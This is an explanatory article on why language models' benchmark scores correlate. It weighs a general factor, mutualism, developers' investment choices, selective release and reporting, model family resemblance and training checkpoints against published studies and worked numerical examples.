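| Task | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 1 |
| Programming | 2 | −1 |
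| History | −2 | 1 |

For mathematics and programming, the total is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1), or 5, so training on either improves the other. For mathematics and history, it is −5. A step of 0.01 on mathematics lowers the mathematics error by 0.10 and the programming error by 0.05, but raises the history error by 0.05. If a developer kept training on mathematics alone, nothing would reverse the rise in history error. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

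Mixing in the old material helps the model retain it. The combined gradient of mathematics and history is (1, 2). A step against it leaves the history error unchanged and lowers the mathematics error by 0.05, half as much as a step on mathematics alone.

Reinforcement learning on one task can also help or hurt performance on others. If a model earns rewards in mathematics by checking its intermediate results, the habit may also help with programming or science. Tricks for solving a certain kind of equation would carry over much less.

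Immediate transfer of this kind is closer to sampling theory than to mutualism, because it comes from parameters that both tasks use. To look for mutualism in a neural network, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on unrelated material, then give both the same training in programming. Immediate transfer would give the first copy a head start in programming. Under mutualism, that copy would also learn more from the programming training. In the earlier equation for fine-tuning, a_m + k_m log₁₀ D, a head start is a higher a_m and faster learning is a higher k_m.

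The correlations show how strongly the skills would have to help one another. If 12 skills had independent limits and helped one another equally, each helping effect would have to be about 0.074 for the skills to correlate at 0.73. By the equilibrium formula, training that raised mathematics by 20 points should then raise each of the other 11 skills by 5.7 points, once they had enough training to reach their new levels.

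Smaller effects would be enough if the limits correlate. They probably do in AI models, since a larger network can learn more of everything. If two skills have limits that correlate at 0.3 and help each other with a strength of 0.3, the skills end up correlated at 0.73. So mutualism could strengthen a correlation that differences in compute initially create.

### An experiment on instruction following

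Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tested immediate transfer on a small scale in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They fine-tuned four base models on IFEval, a benchmark for following precise instructions, and measured the effect on five other benchmarks. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Base model | IFEval | MATH level 5 | BIG-Bench Hard | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
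|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +38 | 0 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +17 | +5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +19 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +47 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

IFEval scores rose by 30 points on average, while the average change on the other benchmarks was almost zero. Of the 20 scores on those other benchmarks, seven rose, ten fell and three stayed the same. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise. The largest loss was on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and the largest gain was in mathematics.

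This is weak evidence against a general ability that any training improves, and against strong immediate transfer. But the models trained on the IFEval benchmark, so part of the 30 points may reflect familiarity with that test rather than a better ability to follow instructions. The experiment also had no second stage of training, so it couldn't show whether the models would have learned mathematics faster afterwards.

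Jin and colleagues also averaged the scores of publicly available instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, leaving out versions specialised in mathematics. On average, the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B scored 46 points higher than the base model on IFEval and 26 points higher on MATH, but 8 points lower on GPQA and 4 points lower on MMLU-Pro. The tuned versions of all four base models had lower average GPQA scores than the base models themselves. Instruction tuning usually includes many kinds of material, so these figures don't show which kinds caused the gains or losses.

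The public versions of Llama-3-8B gained 41 points on IFEval and 6 on MATH. Fine-tuning the model on IFEval alone raised instruction following by nearly as much, 38 points, but did not improve mathematics. The public versions' gain in mathematics therefore probably came from something else in their training.

The experiment covers only one direction, from instruction following to other skills. The results described earlier for narrower training are similar. Fine-tuning on reworded questions from one benchmark mostly failed to help on related ones, and Kim and colleagues call the benefit of narrow training for coding modest. If these results are typical, direct help between skills is too weak and uneven to explain most of the positive manifold, though it could still contribute.

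### A causal chain from 1,500 models

In the main part of their paper, Jin and colleagues try to work out from existing scores which abilities help which others. They used the scores of 4,576 models on the six benchmarks in the table above, taken from the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They could identify the original base model for 3,360 of these models.

Knowing which models share a base model helps rule out some explanations. For example, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B all began with the same pretraining text and compute, so neither can explain the differences between them. Separate principal component analyses of the descendants of the eight most common base models gave nearly the same three main components for five of the base models, but clearly different ones for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pooling every model on the leaderboard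 hides these differences between base models.

Jin and colleagues assume that three hidden abilities determine the six scores, and that the abilities affect one another like this:

z_1 = s_1

z_2 = w_21 z_1 + s_2

z_3 = w_31 z_1 + w_32 z_2 + s_3

The z terms are the abilities and the w terms are the strengths of the effects. Each s is a separate source of variation that fine-tuning can change. The strengths can differ between base models, but the order of the abilities and the way they determine the scores must be the same.

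The method first runs independent component analysis on the descendants of each base model. This analysis looks for sources that are independent of one another, which is stricter than being uncorrelated. It works only if the sources aren't normally distributed, because it relies on the shape of their distributions. The method then searches for one ordering of the abilities that fits all the base models, and measures how far the sources in that solution are from being independent.

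The best solution covered Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Its measure of dependence was 0.04, where 0 means fully independent sources. The first ability closely tracked BIG-Bench Hard, the second IFEval and the third MATH. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a chain from general problem-solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics. For Llama-3-8B, a one-point increase in the first ability raised the second by 2.76 points, but the second also had a large source of variation of its own, with a standard deviation of 24 points. They infer that post-training can change instruction following fairly easily.

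General problem-solving seemed to depend more on pretraining. An S-shaped curve based on pretraining compute, with an adjustment for fine-tuning, explained 57% of the variance in BIG-Bench Hard scores. In this fit, fine-tuned models scored an average of 1.7 points lower than base models with the same compute.

### How far to trust the chain

The method assumes that the sources are independent, which could fail if a skilled team uses better training material for general reasoning, instruction following and mathematics. Its models would then improve in all three even if no ability helped another. Controlling for the base model removes differences in pretraining but not differences in the fine-tuning team's skill. The low measure of dependence shows that the chain fits the data, but a common influence like this could still account for part of what appears as an arrow.

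The choice of base models also matters. Qwen2-7B was one of the five base models with similar components, but the researchers left it out because the chain fitted better without it. They say their causal conclusions apply only to the remaining four, and the link between the hidden abilities and the benchmarks was poor for some other models.

The names of the abilities are also uncertain. Even under ideal conditions, the method can identify each ability only up to a mixture with the ones before it in the chain. Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched individual benchmarks. The second ability still gives the MATH score a weight of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for IFEval, and the third is almost identical to the MATH score. "Instruction following" is therefore partly mathematics, which makes an arrow from one to the other hard to interpret.

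Their fine-tuning experiment supports that arrow for the two Qwen models, whose mathematics scores rose by 5 and 3 points, but not for Llama-3-8B, which is also one of the four models in the chain. Jin and colleagues suggest that following instructions helps a model understand a mathematics problem and put its answer in the right format. If the scores rose mainly because of formatting, the arrow reflects a requirement that both tests share, and the model's mathematical reasoning may not have improved.

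### Why a one-way chain is not mutualism

The chain and the mutualism model have nearly the same mathematical form. Jin and colleagues' equations for the chain can be written as z = Wz + s, and the equilibrium of the mutualism model is x = Mx + K. M allows two abilities to help each other, but W allows an ability to affect only those after it in the chain, because the researchers ruled out feedback loops from the start. Their method would therefore return a one-way chain even if the abilities did help each other, although that chain might fit less well.

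A correlation between two abilities isn't enough to tell whether each improves the other or only one does. Mutual effects of 0.3 give a correlation of 0.55 when the abilities' limits are independent and equally variable. A one-way effect of 0.66 from the first ability to the second gives the same correlation, since 0.66/√(1 + 0.66²) is also 0.55. In the one-way case, improving the second ability would do nothing for the first.

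The chain is closer to Spearman's theory than to mutualism. Its first ability influences the other two and neither influences it, so it acts as a common cause. Instruction following also has its own effect on mathematics.

Extra training on mathematics alone, the experiment suggested earlier, could show whether improving mathematics also improves the abilities that come before it in the chain. Jin and colleagues explain that this is hard because fine-tuning on mathematics often causes catastrophic forgetting and probably changes the other two abilities as well. They leave open how to improve a model's mathematics without harming its other abilities.

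## Developers' choices and the sample of models

A developer that wants a model to be good at both mathematics and programming can pay for training in both. If most developers do that, scores in the two subjects will rise together even if the abilities are unrelated. Developers also decide which models to release and which scores to publish, and those decisions can strengthen or weaken the correlations that researchers find.

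### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI analyzed the scores behind its capabilities index and found that the first component explained about half the variance. The second, much smaller component gave positive weights to tests of office work and of operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and research-level mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

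Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, each of which takes completely separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers invest in all of these abilities.

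Developers have built both specialised and general systems. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

Developers' spending can make scores in two subjects correlate even if ability in one does not affect the other. Suppose that a model's score in each subject equals what its developer spent on that subject, and that three developers have budgets of 10, 20 and 30. If each splits its budget evenly between mathematics and programming, the scores are 5 and 5, 10 and 10, and 15 and 15, and the correlation is perfect. If their priorities differ and the scores are 7 and 3, 8 and 12, and 18 and 12, the correlation is 0.57. Differences in total budget raise the correlation, while differences in priorities lower it.

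Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on multi-step programming tasks and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also invest heavily in specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if any good training improved everything. Epoch AI grants that this specialised training might carry over very well to other tasks, in which case the spending would also fit a deep world.

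Other analyses have found a similar pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind Epoch AI's index. It gives each AI model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, using the same form of equation that Dhar and colleagues applied to single questions. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability number accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, four of the five models highest on the second component were versions of Claude. All three analyses draw partly on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so they do not confirm the pattern independently.

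The pattern counts against a deep world in the strictest sense, where everything besides the general ability is noise. It also fits poorly with a contingent world in which developers have very different priorities. Money spent on mathematics should raise scores on all the mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks should predict one another's scores better than programming benchmarks predict them. BenchPress's results showed no such difference. A contingent world fits this result only if developers spread their effort across subjects in similar proportions.

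Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers haven't trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general component. It is hard to know which tasks qualify when developers don't reveal their training data. People may also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly, in which case the available tests would not be a fair sample.

### What filling in missing scores does

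Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible scores. Their equation works with missing scores, but a standard principal component analysis needs a complete table. Epoch AI therefore kept models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight.

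How an analyst fills in missing scores can substantially change the correlation between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks truly correlate at 0.50, and half the models have no score on the second. If the analyst fills each gap with the best straight-line prediction from the first benchmark, the covariance stays the same, but the filled-in scores vary less than real ones would. The variance of the second benchmark falls from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the correlation rises to 0.50/√0.625 = 0.63. If the analyst instead fills each gap with the second benchmark's average, the correlation falls to 0.35.

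Using similar models is closer to the first of these methods, so it probably strengthens the general component. It could also strengthen Claudiness, because the models most similar to a Claude model will often be other Claude models, and copying their scores would make the family look more uniform than it is.

Even so, filling in missing scores can't be the main source of the general component, because the first component is also large in the complete blocks of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table.

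| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90% |
| 7 | 11 | 78% |
| 10 | 7 | 87% |
| 13 | 6 | 90% |

These figures are higher than Epoch AI's 50%, perhaps because the benchmarks that many developers report tend to be similar. The first block is the most informative because it has by far the most models.

Epoch AI's scoring method also affects how specialised each model appears. The current version of the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning. If one setting is best for mathematics and another for quick factual questions, the model gets both scores, although no single setting achieves both. This could hide trade-offs between abilities.

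### How developers respond to rivals

Developers don't choose their priorities in isolation. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model the choice as a game in which each developer divides its investment among several abilities. Developer i's payoff is

u_i = average over rivals j of Σ w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(total investment)

where θ_ik is the developer's level on ability k, w_k is the weight of that ability in the evaluation, σ converts a lead into a probability of winning a comparison, and c is the cost.

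When all developers are equally good at turning investment into each ability, the game has an equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody gains by changing alone) in which they all build the same model. When they have different strengths, they may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, the first developer gains log(1 + x) in ability 1 from an investment of x, but only a quarter as much in ability 2. The second developer has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment costs either developer 1/18. At equilibrium, both put one unit into their stronger ability and nothing into the other. Investing slightly more in the stronger ability would return 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost, while investing in the weaker one would return only 1/36.

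The abilities correlate at −1 across these two developers, so competition on a shared leaderboard doesn't necessarily produce a positive manifold. In a contingent world, abilities correlate positively only if developers or models differ in their total resources.

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with ratings from LM Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The data covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For each developer's best model, they subtracted the model's overall strength and each category's average from its category ratings, which left its relative strengths. Google's and Meta's models belonged to one cluster, relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models belonged to another. Of 104 combinations of developer and category,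 29 were above or below expectation in every quarter.

Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. When a developer trailed its best rival by 10 more points, it tended to improve by 4.8 points more at its next release, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases. Checks by Raman and colleagues suggest that chance doesn't explain the whole effect, although a developer that scores badly by chance will tend to improve next time. The result fits the contingent world, where developers can work on particular weaknesses, but the researchers say their data can't show that competition caused the improvement. The categories also overlap, since a hard prompt may well be about coding.

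Catching up can raise or lower correlations, depending on which differences between developers shrink. Suppose developers' overall strength has a variance of 100, and their particular strength in each category adds another 100. Any two categories then correlate at 100/200, or 0.50. If developers halve their differences in particular strengths, that part of the variance falls to 25 and the correlation rises to 100/125, or 0.80. If they also halve their differences in overall strength, the correlation falls back to 0.50.

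Both kinds of difference between models have narrowed recently. Specialisation grew and then shrank, while the gap between the top-ranked and tenth-ranked models fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Together, these changes could raise or lower the correlations.

### Removing the trend over time

If the correlation depends on developers' choices, time alone could produce much of it, because every developer keeps working on every ability. Krakauer tested this with 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Fewer than half of the possible scores on his 14 benchmarks were available, so his main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond.

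For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line relating score to release date, then kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. All ten correlations between the remaining differences were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance, down from 90% before the adjustment.

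Krakauer compares the 0.71 with his earlier average of 0.82, which came from a different set of eight benchmarks. For five benchmarks, a first component that explains 90% of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.88, so removing the trend lowered the correlation somewhat more than his comparison suggests. The partial correlation formula gives a similar answer. If release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each of two tests, a correlation of 0.88 falls to (0.88 − 0.60)/0.40, or 0.70.

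Most of the correlation therefore doesn't come from steady improvement over time, which counts against the simplest contingent explanation. Other contingent explanations remain possible because models released in the same month can have very different budgets. For instance, Anthropic released Claude 3 in three versions, and the largest and most expensive would score above the trend over time on most tests.

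The adjustment could also remove too much or too little. If a general ability has been rising over the years, subtracting the trend removes part of that ability. If progress doesn't follow a straight line, models from some periods will be above the line on every benchmark, which leaves a correlation that is still due to time.

### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

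| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks the fall after early 2024 is real. In his account, developers had all taken the same approach, training larger networks on more text, and then began to specialise in areas such as step-by-step reasoning, tool use and programming. When GPQA Diamond is included, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period.

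The samples are too small to establish a decline. For a single pair of benchmarks, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and 0.73 among seven is less than one standard error. The evidence from the last period is even weaker because it includes only four models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, which destroys any real relationship, the first component still explained more than 64% of the variance about one time in 20. With four models, that would happen more often.

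Krakauer also reports that a second component has a variance above 1 in the first and last periods, which is a common sign of a second factor. The figures, 1.24 and 1.88, can't be right if four rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 4. The first component explains 79% of the variance in the first period, which leaves only 0.84 for everything else, and 64% in the last period, which leaves 1.44. So there is no sign of a second factor in the first period, and the sign in the last period is based on four models. Krakauer says the data can't confirm it.

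Even a real decline in correlations could have happened without developers specialising. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods, and models close to the top of a benchmark have less room to differ. As in the example of developers catching up, a narrower spread in overall ability lowers correlations even if no developer's specialised strengths change.

### Negative correlations that the method creates

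Krakauer next removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs beneath the general factor, in which getting better at one thing means getting worse at another.

A short calculation, which is not in his paper, shows that the average would be about the same without any trade-offs. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component. If the weights are exactly equal, removing the component amounts to subtracting each model's average rescaled score from each of its five scores. The five remainders must then add up to zero for every model, so their sum has no variance. Let v be the variance of each remainder and c the average covariance between two of them. Five variances and 20 covariances (each of the ten pairs counts twice)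 make up the variance of the sum:

5v + 20c = 0

so c is −v/4 and the average correlation is −0.25. Benchmarks that measured one general ability plus pure noise would give the same result. With K benchmarks, the figure is −1/(K − 1), so four benchmarks would average −0.33.

The calculation fixes only the average of the remaining correlations, so individual pairs can still be informative. The remaining correlation was +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Even with only 19 models, correlations this far from −0.25 are unlikely to be accidents. Krakauer describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as carrying out procedures. Difficulty could also explain the grouping. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier, so the strongest models all score near the top on both, while their scores still differ on the harder pair.

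His formal test could not have detected a second factor here. It required the second component to have a variance above 1.48, the level that shuffled scores exceed one time in 20, but the first component accounted for 4.5 of the total variance of 5, leaving at most 0.5 for the second. Epoch AI's comparison with random numbers has a milder version of the same problem, which makes its borderline result for Claudiness slightly more impressive.

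### Which models and scores become public

Researchers who study human intelligence try to test a representative sample of people. Nobody can draw such a sample of AI models, because developers release only some of the models they train. The way developers choose which models to release can make abilities correlate among the released models even if they are uncorrelated among all the models trained.

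Suppose a developer trains nine models, one for each combination of a mathematics score of 40, 50 or 60 and a programming score of 40, 50 or 60. The two scores are uncorrelated across the nine models.

| What the developer releases | Scores in mathematics and programming | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models | Every combination | 0 |
| Models with a total of at least 110 | 50 and 60; 60 and 50; 60 and 60 | −0.50 |
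| A series in which each model beats the last on both tests | 40 and 40; 50 and 50; 60 and 60 | 1.00 |

If a developer releases only models whose total score reaches a minimum, a model can make up for weak mathematics with strong programming, which lowers the correlation between the two. Requiring each new model to improve on every test raises the correlation, because the models in a series then rank in the same order on both tests, even if the abilities are unrelated. Developers probably use something between these two rules, since a new flagship model that was clearly worse than its predecessor at anything important would disappoint customers. Requiring improvement on every test mostly affects comparisons between one company's successive models, so removing the trend over time should remove much of its effect.

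A correlation can also rise when developers publish only flattering scores. In the invented table of four models from the first section, mathematics and programming correlated at 0.85, and the main exception was model B, which scored 40 in mathematics but only 20 in programming. If B's developer had left out the programming score, an analyst could have compared only the other three models, and the correlation would have been 1.00.

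How often this happens is hard to determine. Roughly four in five of the scores in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table come from the model providers' own materials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark and found that 98.2% had results from only one party, which leaves no second result to compare. Scores can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a benchmark that didn't exist when the model came out.

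A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) in one month before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed a few companies to do this without publishing the other scores. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

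Luck of this kind usually weakens correlations, because a version that was lucky on one benchmark won't be equally lucky on the rest. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that the top score on a leaderboard overstates the winner's ability even without private testing, because rank depends on luck as well as ability. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many test questions.

### The incentive to prepare for particular tests

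Leaderboards also give developers a reason to train for particular benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, analyse this as a game. Each model has an underlying quality, and its developer can buy a higher score through extra preparation. The developer's payoff is

reward for the model's rank − cost of the extra preparation

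They prove that under current practice, the competition generally has no equilibrium.

Suppose, for example, that model A would score 62 without preparation and model B would score 60. First place is worth 10 to either developer, second place is worth nothing, and each extra point costs 1. B's developer pays 3 to reach 63 and take the lead, A's developer pays 2 to reach 64, and they keep overtaking each other until A reaches 70. B's developer would then have to pay 11 to take the lead, which is more than first place is worth, so it stops paying. A would now win without preparation, so A's developer stops too, which gives B's developer a reason to start again.

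If the benchmark's organisers first give both models the same training for the test, as in the train-before-test experiment, further gains become much more expensive. If each extra point costs 20, B's developer would have to spend at least 40 to win a prize of 10, so neither developer spends anything and the better model stays ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions this is the only equilibrium and that it ranks models by their underlying quality. In their case study, after 3,000 steps of shared training, a model would need at least 384,668 more steps to overtake another.

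The proof assumes an underlying quality, so it can't be evidence that models have a general ability. The effect of a developer's extra preparation on correlations depends on whether it goes to one benchmark or many. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. If some developers have much more of this data than others, their models will score higher on Arena-style tests without necessarily improving on other tests, which weakens the correlation between the two kinds.

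### Family trees of models

Many public models are modified copies of others, so a table with hundreds of rows may contain far fewer independent cases. Copies can raise or lower a correlation. In the invented table, the correlation between mathematics and programming rises from 0.85 to 0.96 if models A and D, the weakest and strongest in mathematics, each appear ten times. If only model B appears ten times, the correlation falls to 0.80.

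Copies also make a result look more certain than it is. If 100 models come from four families of near-identical models, the sample provides little more information than four models would. With only four independent models and normally distributed scores, two unrelated abilities will show a correlation above 0.50 a quarter of the time.

Ilić and Gignac removed duplicates, which helps with exact or near copies. Jin and colleagues dealt with shared ancestry more directly by comparing descendants of one base model. Both methods require knowing which models are related, and developers often don't disclose this.

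Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, worked out relationships from the models' outputs, using a method from population genetics. They gave each model the same 128 fragments of text, asked it to continue each one 32 times, and recorded the first four characters of every continuation. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P_1 P_2 / √(Σ P_1² × Σ P_2²)

where P_1 and P_2 are the proportions of times the two models gave a particular continuation, and the sums cover all the fragments and continuations. Suppose there is one fragment with two possible continuations. The first model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, and the second model 60% and 40%. Then S is 0.56/√(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94. Models that never give the same continuation have a similarity of 0.

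Yax and colleagues converted the similarities into distances and built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models. The trees mostly grouped the models into their known families. For five related models from the company Mistral, the tree's branching matched their real history.

The distances also helped predict benchmark scores, even though the text fragments came from other sources. Because models in the same family tend to have similar scores, the researchers tested each prediction on a family they had left out entirely. An analyst who splits models at random will often train a prediction method on one version of Llama and test it on another, and may mistake similarity within a family for a relationship that holds across models in general.

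### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can also be alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, where picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

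On the Hugging Face questions, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different makers and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

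The comparison with random choice exaggerates how related the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If models choose one wrong option in 75% of their mistakes and each of the other two in 12.5%, two unrelated models would agree 59% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), which is almost exactly the HELM average. Mistakes in the answer key could explain why accurate models agree more, since they would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Neither explanation accounts for the extra agreement between models from the same company.

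*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked models to forecast events instead of choosing from answer options. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising outcomes push everyone's errors in the same direction, which raises the correlation for people as well as models. The human figures come from other research with different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the flagship models of three competing companies seem much less independent than three people.

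### When new models differ from old ones

The similarity between models affects attempts to shorten testing. Several methods run a new model on a small number of a benchmark's questions and predict its full score from earlier models' results. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark and no more than 50 questions per new model.

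When the new and old models came from the same mixture, a simple method did better than most of the others. It picked questions at random and used the old models' results to learn how to predict a model's full score from its answers to those questions. On average, its error was 37% smaller than the error from reporting the percentage of sampled questions the new model got right.

The researchers then used the weaker models to predict the scores of the best ones, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a new flagship. Most methods were no better than the simple percentage. Only a method that adjusts its predictions using the new model's own answers did better, and only modestly. Across the experiments, predictions were more accurate when a new model's answers more closely matched those of the old ones. The simple percentage, which doesn't use data from other models, was about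 as accurate for new models that resembled the old ones as for those that didn't.

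## Checkpoints of a single training run

Differences between developers complicate comparisons of released models. Researchers can avoid them by following a single model as it trains. Developers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a few projects publish theirs. The best known are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

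All the checkpoints of one run share a network design, a developer and usually a mixture of training text. If mathematics and history scores rise together during the run, the reason can't be that some companies have larger budgets, release only their best models or publish only flattering scores. The scores could still rise together because the two tests share skills or a format, or because each checkpoint has had more compute and text than the one before.

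### Any two rising series correlate

The numbers from 1 to 10 and their squares correlate at 0.97 because both series rise. Scores on different tests during a training run can correlate for the same reason. Suppose a model has these scores at five checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 20 | 22 | 32 | 34 |
| Programming | 10 | 12 | 22 | 24 | 34 |

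The scores correlate at 0.90. But the gains are 10, 2, 10 and 2 in mathematics and 2, 10, 2 and 10 in programming. These gains correlate at −1 because the model always improves most in one subject when it improves least in the other.

Researchers can remove the trend and correlate what is left. Krakauer did this for different models, and their scores still correlated positively. However, subtracting a straight line may not remove enough of the trend. The squares and cubes of 1 to 10 both curve upward, so after the best straight line is subtracted from each, the remainders correlate at 0.99. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, therefore also tries quadratic and logarithmic trends. It treats whole runs, not checkpoints, as independent cases, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

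Another remedy is to correlate the changes between checkpoints, but measured changes are noisy. Suppose a model's true gains vary with a standard deviation of one point, and each measured score has a random error with the same standard deviation. A measured gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains two errors, and only a third of its variance comes from true gains. Even if the true gains on two tests correlated perfectly, the measured gains would correlate at only 0.33. *MaP* (2025) found sharp rises and drops in scores even late in training, and got steadier results by merging four to eight neighbouring checkpoints.

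*OmniVChat* (2026) tracked a model through 1,000 steps of training for spoken and visual conversation, with 51 measurements on each of three test sets. When neighbouring checkpoints were averaged, the gains on two of the sets correlated at 0.91 and went in the same direction in seven of nine cases. Gains between single checkpoints went in the same direction less often. Both sets test the same kind of conversation, so the result provides little evidence about whether different abilities improve together. The gains may also correlate because models tend to learn quickly at first and slowly later.

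Researchers can avoid the trend in two other ways. They can train several copies of a model from different random starts and compare them after the same amount of training, or they can alter the training text and see which scores change.

### What each explanation predicts

Under Spearman's equation, the change in a model's score on test i between two checkpoints is

Δx_i = l_i Δg + Δe_i

where Δ means "change in". If the specific changes, Δe_i, are unrelated, all tests should tend to gain most when g does, in proportion to their loadings. The other explanations predict different patterns.

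| Explanation | Changes between checkpoints, after removing the trend | Copies with different random starts, at the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | All tests gain most at the same times | A copy that is ahead on one test tends to be ahead on all |
| Sampling | Tests gain together when the model learns a skill they share | A lead extends only to tests that share the skills behind it |
| Mutualism | A gain on one test is followed by faster gains on others | A lead on one test gradually spreads to others |
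| Separate skills, more training | Changes are unrelated | Leads are unrelated |

Sampling is again hard to distinguish from a common cause if every test uses a large random share of the skills, so the best comparisons would use tests that share as few skills as possible. Mutualism is the only one of the four explanations in which the order of events matters, but a delayed gain is weak evidence for it, because a common cause could also raise scores on an easy test before a hard one.

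### Prediction loss as the shared driver

Pretraining directly reduces only the prediction loss, so the loss is an obvious candidate for what drives all the scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved roughly 200 checkpoints, one about every 43 billion tokens (words or word fragments), and tested them on 12 tasks, six in each language.

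Correlations between task scores and the loss ranged from −0.83 to −0.99. Scores on eight of the tasks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, improved from the beginning. Scores on the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2.

Loss falls and scores rise in any successful run, so a correlation between them is unremarkable. A better reason to take the loss seriously is that the three models' results lay on the same curve. At a given loss, a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly. Du and colleagues found the same for 28 smaller models, each trained separately on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Model size and the amount of training text seemed to matter little beyond their effect on the loss.

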